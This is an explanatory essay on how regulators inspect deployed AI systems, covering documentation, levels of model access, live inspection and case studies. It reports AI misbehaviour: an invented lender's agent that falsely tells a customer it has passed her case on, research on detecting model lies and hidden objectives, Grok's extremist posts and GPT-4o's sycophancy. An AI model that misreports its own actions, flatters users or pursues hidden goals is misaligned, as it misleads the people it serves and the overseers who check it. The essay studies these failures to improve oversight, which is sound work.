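# What regulators can learn by inspecting a deployed AI system in its operating environment

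## What is a deployed AI system, and what are the ways to inspect it?

AI inspection means checking, from outside the company responsible, how an AI system behaves and whether it complies with the law. Inspectors include data-protection authorities, financial supervisors, newer authorities under AI laws, private auditors and a few research groups. They can read the company's documentation, test the model at the centre of the system, or examine the whole system while real customers and staff use it. Examining a system in use takes longer and is more intrusive than reading documentation, so a regulator that asks to do it should know which failures it could not find any other way. Identifying those failures first requires distinguishing the model from the system around it.

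### The model and the system

An AI model is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights, which are set during training. To produce an output, a computer runs an input through a fixed sequence of calculations using those weights. The file can't do anything or interact with anyone until a computer runs it.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found inconsistent definitions of AI models and systems, especially of the boundary between the two. They propose that a component is part of the model if it consists of trained parameters, and that the model also includes the architecture, which specifies how to compute with those parameters. A prompt, a database that the model consults and the temperature setting, which controls how the software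 picks each next word, are therefore outside the model. A small set of extra trained weights added to a purchased model is part of it. Content filters can be inside or outside the model, depending on whether they were trained.

The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction between models and systems. Its Recital 97, which Sun and colleagues quote, states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission applies this to AI agents, which are programs that take actions as well as produce text. It says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

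Companies' labels don't reliably distinguish models from systems. Sun and colleagues point out that OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. They also note that Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering.

A *deployed system* is broader than any of these definitions. It is a model together with everything it runs with in service, including its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and thresholds, the staff who operate it and the people who use it. Sun and colleagues exclude what users type because it passes through the system and isn't part of its configuration. An inspector has less reason to exclude it, because an agent that copes with one sort of customer may fail with another. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026)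 argue that risk arises from the way digital systems, hardware and a company's governance interact. They use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

### A lender's customer-service agent

Imagine a consumer lender that rents a general-purpose model from an AI company and has it answer customers who write in about their loans.

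The model receives the lender's *system prompt* before every conversation. This is a page of instructions on tone, subjects to avoid and when to bring in a human. Software then looks up *retrieved data*, here the customer's account record and the relevant pages of the lender's policy manual, and adds it beside the customer's message. The agent has *tools*, which are functions it can call to look up a balance or move a payment date, and *permissions* determine which of those calls are allowed. *Filters* check the text going into and out of the model, and would block a reply containing another customer's account number.

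A separate scoring program rates each message from 0 to 1 for signs that the writer can no longer afford the loan. When a message scores above the *decision threshold* of 0.6, the conversation goes to the lender's hardship team. The team's members are *human operators*, as is the manager who reads a sample of transcripts each week. The *users* are the customers, some of whom write in anger, write in their second language, or leave out an important fact.

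The system also has an *update process*. The lender's staff can edit the prompt and the manual on any working day, and the AI company may replace the model without changing the product's name. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats such silent updates as a basic problem for anyone investigating an incident, since the system that caused the harm may no longer exist by the time the investigator arrives.

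In spring the agent works well. It can read accounts but not change them, and its prompt includes an instruction to refer anyone who mentions trouble paying to the lender's hardship team. When a customer writes that she has lost her job, the agent tells her about the team and transfers her to it.

By autumn the hardship team has a long queue. A manager adds a line to the prompt asking the agent to settle conversations without a handover where it can, and raises the threshold to 0.9. An engineer gives the agent permission to reschedule loans. The same customer sends the same message, which scores 0.7, so she stays with the agent. It moves her to a longer term that costs her more interest and never mentions the payment holiday she qualifies for. It ends by falsely telling her that it has passed her case to the hardship team. The weights have not changed since spring, so a byte-by-byte comparison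 of the model files would show no difference.

The example is invented, but the mechanism is common. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that scaffolding, the software that assembles an agent's prompts and manages its loop of actions, can change performance significantly while the underlying model stays the same. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court also distinguished the model from what was built around it. The court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material, and placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because components they had added had drawn the material out of it.

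### Alignment-relevant failures

Some failures in a deployed system are ordinary malfunctions. Others are *alignment-relevant failures*, in which the system pursues something other than what its developer, operator or user intended, or misleads them about what it did. The autumn agent's failure was of this second kind, because it assured the customer that it had made a referral when it had not.

Suppose that a bug in the lender's balance service counts one day's interest twice, and the agent passes on the inflated figure. The customer again receives a false statement and may lose money as a result. But the agent looked up the balance as she asked and repeated what came back, so this is only a software fault. Brundage and colleagues similarly divide unintended behaviour into pursuing a wrong goal and performing unreliably.

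The definition doesn't require intent in any human sense. The agent may have produced the sentence about the hardship team only because such polite endings were common in its training data, and the customer would be just as deceived. The definition is awkward to apply when the people it mentions want different things. The manager wanted fewer handovers and got them. Whether the agent also failed the lender depends on what the manager meant by "where it can". To find out, an inspector would have to see the prompt and probably talk to the manager.

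### What an inspector does

In a *documentation review*, the inspector judges the system from written material such as technical files, impact assessments, test reports and contracts. France's data-protection authority, CNIL (2020), sends the organisation a questionnaire and expects supporting evidence with the answers. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a template for its AI audit reports that describes a desk-based review of selected policies, remote interviews with staff and a "virtual review" of the evidence. At the lender, an inspector working this way would read the hardship policy, the AI company's system card and whichever version of the prompt the lender had on file.

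*Model access* means permission to work with the model directly. With black-box access, the inspector sends the model inputs and studies the outputs, usually by script and in large numbers. With white-box access, the inspector can also examine the model's weights and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer), and can retrain the model to see what it is capable of. The term "grey-box access" has two meanings. Charnock and colleagues use it for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and records of tool calls, with no view of the internals. A regulator offered grey-box access should ask the company which kind it means.

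How much model access an inspector needs has long been disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum, partly on the ground that the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the lender's agent with its autumn prompt and permissions in place, and the model lacks evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors need to see inside the model, which allows stronger attacks and fuller interpretation, and also need "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation and deployment details.

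More recent experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how far into the model they could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The experiments mostly used small classifiers for which the researchers knew the right answer, so the results can help regulators decide what to ask for, but not exactly how much.

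*Live inspection* means examining a deployed system while it operates. The inspector might sit beside a member of the hardship team as cases arrive, ask an engineer to open the settings page and show which prompt is in use, or write to the agent through the lender's chat window as a customer would. Typing the same question into the AI company's developer interface would be model access only, because the lender's prompt and tools would be missing. Much of live inspection relies on *production logs*, the records of what a system received, did and returned in real use. An inspector at the lender could pull all the autumn conversations in which the agent said it had made a referral and check them against the hardship team's queue.

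Inspecting an AI system after the fact depends on which records still exist. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence a system leaves by how fast it disappears. Among the first to disappear is the full text the model had when it answered, including the prompt, the retrieved pages and the customer's message. This text is lost when the request ends unless someone has arranged to save it. Logs last longer, if the company has switched logging on. A policy manual also survives, but only in its current edition. The weights and training data last longest, but the AI company usually holds them, and the firm that first notices the harm can't access them.

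In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, which is also hypothetical and resembles the lender's, a financial firm's assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The AI company has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm has logs and tool records, and can give a medium-confidence account of what happened in its own software. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm chooses to hand over, then learns that the AI company has since updated the model. It can say with confidence only that harm occurred. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this limited view typical for a regulator, but it results from what the regulator can access, and a right to the logs would change it.

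### On-site and live are different things

The term *on-site inspection* means that an inspection takes place at the firm's premises, but it does not specify the method. CNIL runs four kinds of investigation. Its officers can visit a company, interview staff, open computer programs and take copies. They can also summon the company to a hearing at CNIL's offices and have it provide access to its information system from there, which allows a live inspection without a visit. In an online investigation, they use the company's website or app from their desks, under an assumed identity if necessary. The fourth kind is a questionnaire. CNIL can combine all four, and may review a company's documents before visiting.

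Inspectors can also spend a visit reading a company's own evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a plan for staff of Transluce, an AI research organisation, to spend six weeks on OpenAI's premises reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations. The review will cover the company's tests rather than a product in use.

### Who sends the inspector

A regulator's authority comes from statute, and the company cannot choose its inspectors. If the person in charge of a building refuses entry to CNIL's officers, CNIL's chair can ask a judge to authorise the inspection. In urgent cases, the chair can get this authorisation in advance, without warning the company. French law punishes obstruction with a year's imprisonment and a fine of up to €15,000. Obstruction includes giving officers information that does not match the records as they stood when the officers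 asked for them. This would cover a lender that was asked for its prompt and edited it before handing it over. Companies cannot cite professional secrecy to refuse CNIL access to their software, except to protect lawyers' or journalists' confidences.

A commissioned auditor works for the company under a contract and can insist on what the contract provides. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an audit's timing and scope and the publication of its results. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait through a cooling-off period before moving between audit work and industry.

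An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company, at the company's invitation, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, with company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

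An assessor of this kind may see far more than a regulator does, but it cannot compel access. Apollo Research, which studies whether models try to subvert human control, placed six people inside OpenAI for four months. By early December it was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. Apollo could not ask a court to intervene, but its agreement lets it tell the public about the conditions and limits of its access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this term essential.

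## What can a regulator learn from the documents and the model alone?

A regulator usually starts with documents, because the company has to write them anyway and reading them doesn't interrupt a running service. The EU's AI Act is most detailed about "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 11*, which gives the rule as amended in 2026, requires the *provider* of such a system to write a technical file before the system goes on the market or into service, and to keep it up to date. The provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses someone else's system is a *deployer*.

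### What a technical file can establish

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's required contents under nine headings. The file begins with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name and the version. It then describes how the provider built the system: which pre-trained models or outside tools it used, what it wanted the system to optimise, which trade-offs it accepted, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. The section on testing must cover the test data and the measures of accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, and include every test report, dated and signed by the person responsible. Further headings cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, the human oversight the system needs, risk management, changes over the system's life and a plan for monitoring it after release.

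The documents contain some information that no test of the model could supply, such as the purpose its provider intended. If that purpose is screening job applicants, a regulator can see that an employer is misusing the tool when it uses it to choose whom to lay off. Signatures on the documents identify people to question. A statistician can use the test reports to check whether the tests covered the sort of people the system is now used to assess. If a report is missing, the provider has to explain whether it skipped the test or kept the result out of the file.

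But the file describes the system its provider built, and the one in use may differ. Suppose the lender had bought its customer-service agent ready-made from a vendor, and the law classed the agent as high-risk. Annex IV covers relevant changes "made by the provider". The manager's extra line in the prompt and the higher threshold would be the deployer's changes, so the vendor's file could be complete and accurate without mentioning either. Annex IV also requires an assessment of the human oversight the system needs, but that assessment doesn't show whether the hardship team has time to provide it. The monitoring plan need not include any results. Smaller companies may give all this information on a simplified form. An authority can ask for more than the file, including source code under strict conditions, but it first has to know what is missing.

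### New York's hiring audits

New York City has relied on a much shorter document since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144 on automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7.

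A ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign in US employment law, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

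The students couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Others may have had an audit done but withheld it to avoid legal risk. An employer could also have decided that its tool was outside the law, which applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count only the employers that comply.

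Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools' outcomes may really have differed that little between groups, but an employer with a ratio of 0.6 had good reason not to publish it. The figure could help someone bring a discrimination case, and such a case could cost much more than the maximum fine for non-compliance, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. The published audits are therefore weak evidence of what the unpublished ones found.

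These counts come from the law's first months. A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

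*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the same figures and adds that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The figures count potential violations, and one company may account for several. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so both firms stand to gain if employers worry about enforcement. I see no sign that this affected the numbers.

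Both reviews worked from published documents, so the difference in their findings came from how carefully each side read them. City staff did not follow their own "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. For these 32 companies, a competent desk review would have found much more than the city did, without a visit or access to the tools.

Reading the published audits more carefully would not have helped the department assess employers that published nothing. The department took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified employers with published audits. For other employers, it relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead. Wright and colleagues read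 the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. It agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show how much weight a recruiter gives the score. That weight determines whether the law applies, and an employer's website won't reveal it. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and WilmerHale was advising companies to inventory their automated hiring tools (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026).

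### How much does it help to see inside the model?

A regulator with access to the model can test some of the claims in the documents. In experiments that used small neural networks as auditors, Goyal and colleagues measured the value of three resources: data, computing power and access to the model's internals.

They trained each of these networks, called *probes*, on examples with known answers and then scored it on new examples. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the numbers behind that output, which were a raw score for a classifier or the probabilities of the words in a language model's reply. Higher levels added activations from the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts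 available, and computing power by the size of the probe. They tried each combination 64 times, with different random starting points.

| Audit task | Models audited | Data | Size of probe, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a manipulated response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
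| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average prediction for one group and its average prediction for another:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Each classifier took five inputs, including group membership. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding unequal treatment in some and penalising it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. A larger probe reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

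This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs can measure it more precisely by collecting more of them. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many queries cut it in half. To find out whether the lender's scoring program gives lower scores to people writing in their second language, an inspector would do better to ask for another thousand messages than for the model's weights.

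**Manipulation.** In the second task, a dishonest developer receives a query and reports the model's response to a different input. The researchers made the switch hard to spot by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by how likely it was to rank a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

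When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a bare "yes" carries no trace of the input that produced it. Averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score added 0.08 and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the prediction.

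These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so access made detection possible but not reliable. A developer might also forge the activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a yes to a no.

**Lies.** The third task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from the public dataset Liars' Bench. In the training transcripts, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system prompt instructed the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

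Adding one hidden layer to the probes raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with no hidden layers reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while those with one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The averages hide large differences between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Mistral was also the only model on which extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. If a regulator bases a rule on access on tests of one model, the rule could be wrong for another.

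The probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, a model under pressure to prevent harm gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral on those lies, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies without being told to.

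That is a serious limitation for the lender's inspector. Nobody told the agent to claim that it had passed the customer's case to the hardship team, so a detector trained on lies that models were instructed to tell might well miss the claim. The inspector could find out whether the claim was true by looking in the team's queue.

The study's main advice to regulators is to specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit, rather than arguing about access alone. The scores are minimums, because a better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources.

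### Hidden objectives and biased networks

The case for deeper access is stronger when an auditor doesn't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an auditing game in which teams examined a language model with a hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model through an API, the interface programmers use to reach a model, did not.

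A hidden objective may affect a model's behaviour only in certain situations, and an auditor limited to queries has to think of those situations before testing them. Training data can suggest which situations to test. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so its result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. A regulator that wanted to repeat its success should ask for the training data as well as the weights.

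The game supports the argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) supports the opposite conclusion for a different sort of model. Liu and Yang simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict which of them would die within a month. In the records used to train one network, they lowered the risk for women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. This imitated an error that could occur if families took dying relatives home and the hospital never recorded the deaths. The network learned the error and put this group's odds of death at about a fifth of the odds given by a network trained on correct records.

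The auditor was OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which had a tool for running calculations. In some runs the tool contained the network's weights, and in others it only returned predictions for imaginary patients that Astra supplied. Astra identified the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. In six runs on a control network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights.

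Liu and Yang also planted relationships in larger networks, such as a risk that began to rise once a laboratory value passed a certain point. With the calculator, Astra found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It again did about as well from predictions alone. With the weights but no calculator, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457 weights, because it couldn't do enough arithmetic.

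Ordinary software also did quite well. A script that searched combinations of up to three yes-or-no characteristics, with an optional age limit, found the biased group in under a second, although it put the age boundary at 70. Liu and Yang had designed this search with the form of the fault in mind, whereas Astra had to design its own. A regulator that already suspects a particular kind of bias may be able to find it without the weights or a language model.

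Several features of this experiment made the networks easier to audit without their weights. The networks had at most 20 inputs, so Astra could test a wide range of patients, whereas a language model accepts almost any text. Llama, the model in the lie-detection study, has 70 billion parameters, nearly two million times as many as the biggest clinical network. The tool returned its true output for every query, and that output was a continuous score rather than just a prediction of death or survival. Liu and Yang's "black box" therefore included information that Goyal and colleagues gave their probes only at the second level of access.

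The number of queries also matters. Liu and Yang compare their results with Nusrat and Nusrat's study of small networks for planning radiotherapy, in which an auditor with no calculator and a limited number of queries did worse than one reading the weights. Liu and Yang conclude that the outcome depends on how many queries and how much computation the auditor is allowed. That fits the small networks in both studies, but it doesn't hold in general, because in the manipulation experiment no number of queries helped a probe that saw only yes-or-no answers.

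So Casper and colleagues were right that audits for concealed objectives or falsified responses need access to the weights, but many audits of bias don't. A regulator that demands the weights should be able to explain what it will do with them that it couldn't do with more queries.

Sometimes a regulator can't query the model, perhaps because the company has already replaced it. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to study the model's decisions from recorded inputs and outputs. The method fits a formula in which each feature of a case raises or lowers the predicted decision. During fitting, it hides random sets of features so that the formula can make a rough prediction from the rest. Two common alternatives, SHAP and LIME, query the model on altered versions of the case, by default 500 times per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

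The method can also use facts that the model never received. An investigator with a hiring tool's records and the applicants' details could check whether an applicant's sex helps to predict rejection, even if the tool had no field for it. A positive result would give the investigator a reason to look further, but it would not establish the cause, since sex might be correlated with something the tool used, such as years of experience. The check requires no other information.

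### What complete weights leave out

Suppose a company gives a regulator a model's architecture and all its weights, along with enough computing power to run the model. The regulator can then calculate how the model responds to any input, but still doesn't know which inputs the model receives.

This matters even for a simple measure of fairness. The gap that Goyal and colleagues estimated depends on the population as well as the classifier. They held the population fixed to compare audits, but real employers have different applicants. A hiring tool might pass everyone with at least five years' experience. If 60% of the men and 57% of the women who apply to one employer have that much, the women's impact ratio is 0.95. If the figures at another employer are 60% and 36%, the ratio is 0.6. The weights are identical in both cases, so an auditor needs to know who applied to calculate either ratio.

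A language model's weights don't include the system prompt, the retrieved data or the user's message, which are all part of its input. They also don't include the rest of the system, such as the permissions and the decision threshold, or show what people do with the model's output. One recruiter may read every application and glance at the score, while another rejects everyone below 70 without opening the file.

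The weights also don't include the training data or show whether it was accurate. In the clinical experiment, Astra could tell that the network rated women farmers over 65 as much safer than their other characteristics implied. Neither the weights nor the predictions could show whether these women really survived more often or their deaths had gone unrecorded. Liu and Yang knew the answer because they had created the error. A hospital inspector would have to trace what happened to the patients.

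A regulator also needs to know whether it has the right weights and how long its findings will hold. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For the lender, one condition would be that the threshold stays at 0.6, which an auditor could check only in the lender's own settings.

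Finally, a model's weights don't record what the system has done, so an inspector would need the original log to find out what the agent told the customer. Running her conversation through the model again might produce the same false assurance about the hardship team, or a different reply if the software picks words partly at random.

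## Which failures appear only when the system is in use?

Two kinds of failure appear only in deployment. *Environment failures* lie in a system's surroundings, such as a setting, a permission or the habits of the staff. The lender's threshold of 0.9 is one example, and no test of the model would reveal it. *Latent failures* are already in the weights when the company releases the model, but they are so rare, or depend so much on context, that tests miss them. For example, a model might question a user's wild suspicion in its first reply and endorse it in its fortieth.

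A failure first noticed in use might still have been found in a laboratory. An inspector needs a copy of the real settings, and sometimes the real staff, to reproduce an environment failure before release, and needs more inputs or better-chosen ones to find a latent failure. Either may be possible in a laboratory if the inspector knows what to copy or which inputs to try.

### Grok's retired instructions

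In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the posts to an update that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update, which stayed live for 16 hours, changed code upstream of the bot and accidentally restored instructions that xAI had retired. One of these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

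By that account, Grok's failure was an environment failure, a kind long known in software. In 2012, disused code also started running again at the trading firm Knight Capital.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, emphasizes different causes. She reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that Grok's training probably also played a part. Both accounts could be right. An instruction to match the tone of an extremist post does harm only if the model follows it, and Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". An investigator could separate the causes by giving the model the same posts with and without the retired instructions, then trying those instructions on other companies' models.

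Anyone could read the new line about political incorrectness, and it might have worried a careful reader. But no document would have listed instructions that xAI didn't know were in use. A test of the whole bot would have been more likely to reveal the problem, provided that xAI ran it with the new code in place and included some offensive posts among the inputs. Testing the model alone would have left out the instructions that xAI blamed.

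A regulator who inspected Grok at one random moment in 2025 would probably have missed the update. It was live for sixteen hours, about 0.2% of the year, so the chance of catching it was roughly 1 in 550. An inspector could have reconstructed it afterwards from the production logs and a history of the prompt. Users noticed the problem first, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that xAI thanked the "millions of users on X" for helping it to identify the problem quickly. Grok makes its mistakes in public, whereas the lender's customers each see only their own conversation, and a customer who believes that the hardship team has her case has no reason to complain.

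### An update that passed its tests

The fault in the April 2025 GPT-4o update was in the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version, used in ChatGPT, was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

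The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a company scores a model's replies and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

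Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experts also spent time talking to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small number of real users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than the experts' unease and launched the new version.

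The A/B test was a kind of live inspection, since it used the real product and real customers. Its results were still misleading, because the test measured what people liked, and people often like flattery. A regulator watching OpenAI's dashboard would have seen a successful trial.

An inspector could have learned more by comparing OpenAI's Model Spec with the company's list of deployment tests. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet none of the tests measured it. A test for sycophancy isn't hard to design. With only black-box access, an inspector could ask the model to assess the same poor business plan twice, presenting it once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the answers.

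So GPT-4o is a rather poor example of a latent failure. The sycophancy was in the weights, but it was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days, and the tests missed it because nobody had built one for it. Part of the problem may have depended on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of them made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it found no evidence that this happened broadly. A tester with a new account would have had no such memories. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), adds that it had focused on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

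### Harm that builds up over a conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which gave them data an outside researcher couldn't have collected.

The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave people with less control over their own lives. The assistant might confirm false beliefs, such as a theory that the user's relatives are spying on him. It might make moral judgments on the user's behalf, such as declaring a partner "toxic". Or it might take over personal decisions, even writing the break-up message that the user then sends. They call these *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

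A small version of Claude first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated each kind of potential in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also summarised groups of similar conversations so the researchers could describe patterns while protecting users' privacy.

Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common of the three at that level, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer, but each exceeded 1 in 10,000. In 0.048% of conversations, the transcript contained signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues consider these last two figures minimums, because someone who regrets following the assistant's advice may not come back to say so.

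A rate of 1 in 1,300 shows why ordinary testing would struggle. Suppose that a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random and judges every one correctly. The chance of seeing no severe case of false belief is

(1 − 0.00076)^1000 ≈ 0.47,

so the tester would miss the problem almost half the time. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, the tester would need about 3,900 conversations. Choosing them well would help. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind about 8% of the time, while software development, at about 40% of all use, stayed below 1%. A test set that copied the overall mix of traffic would spend much of its effort where little goes wrong.

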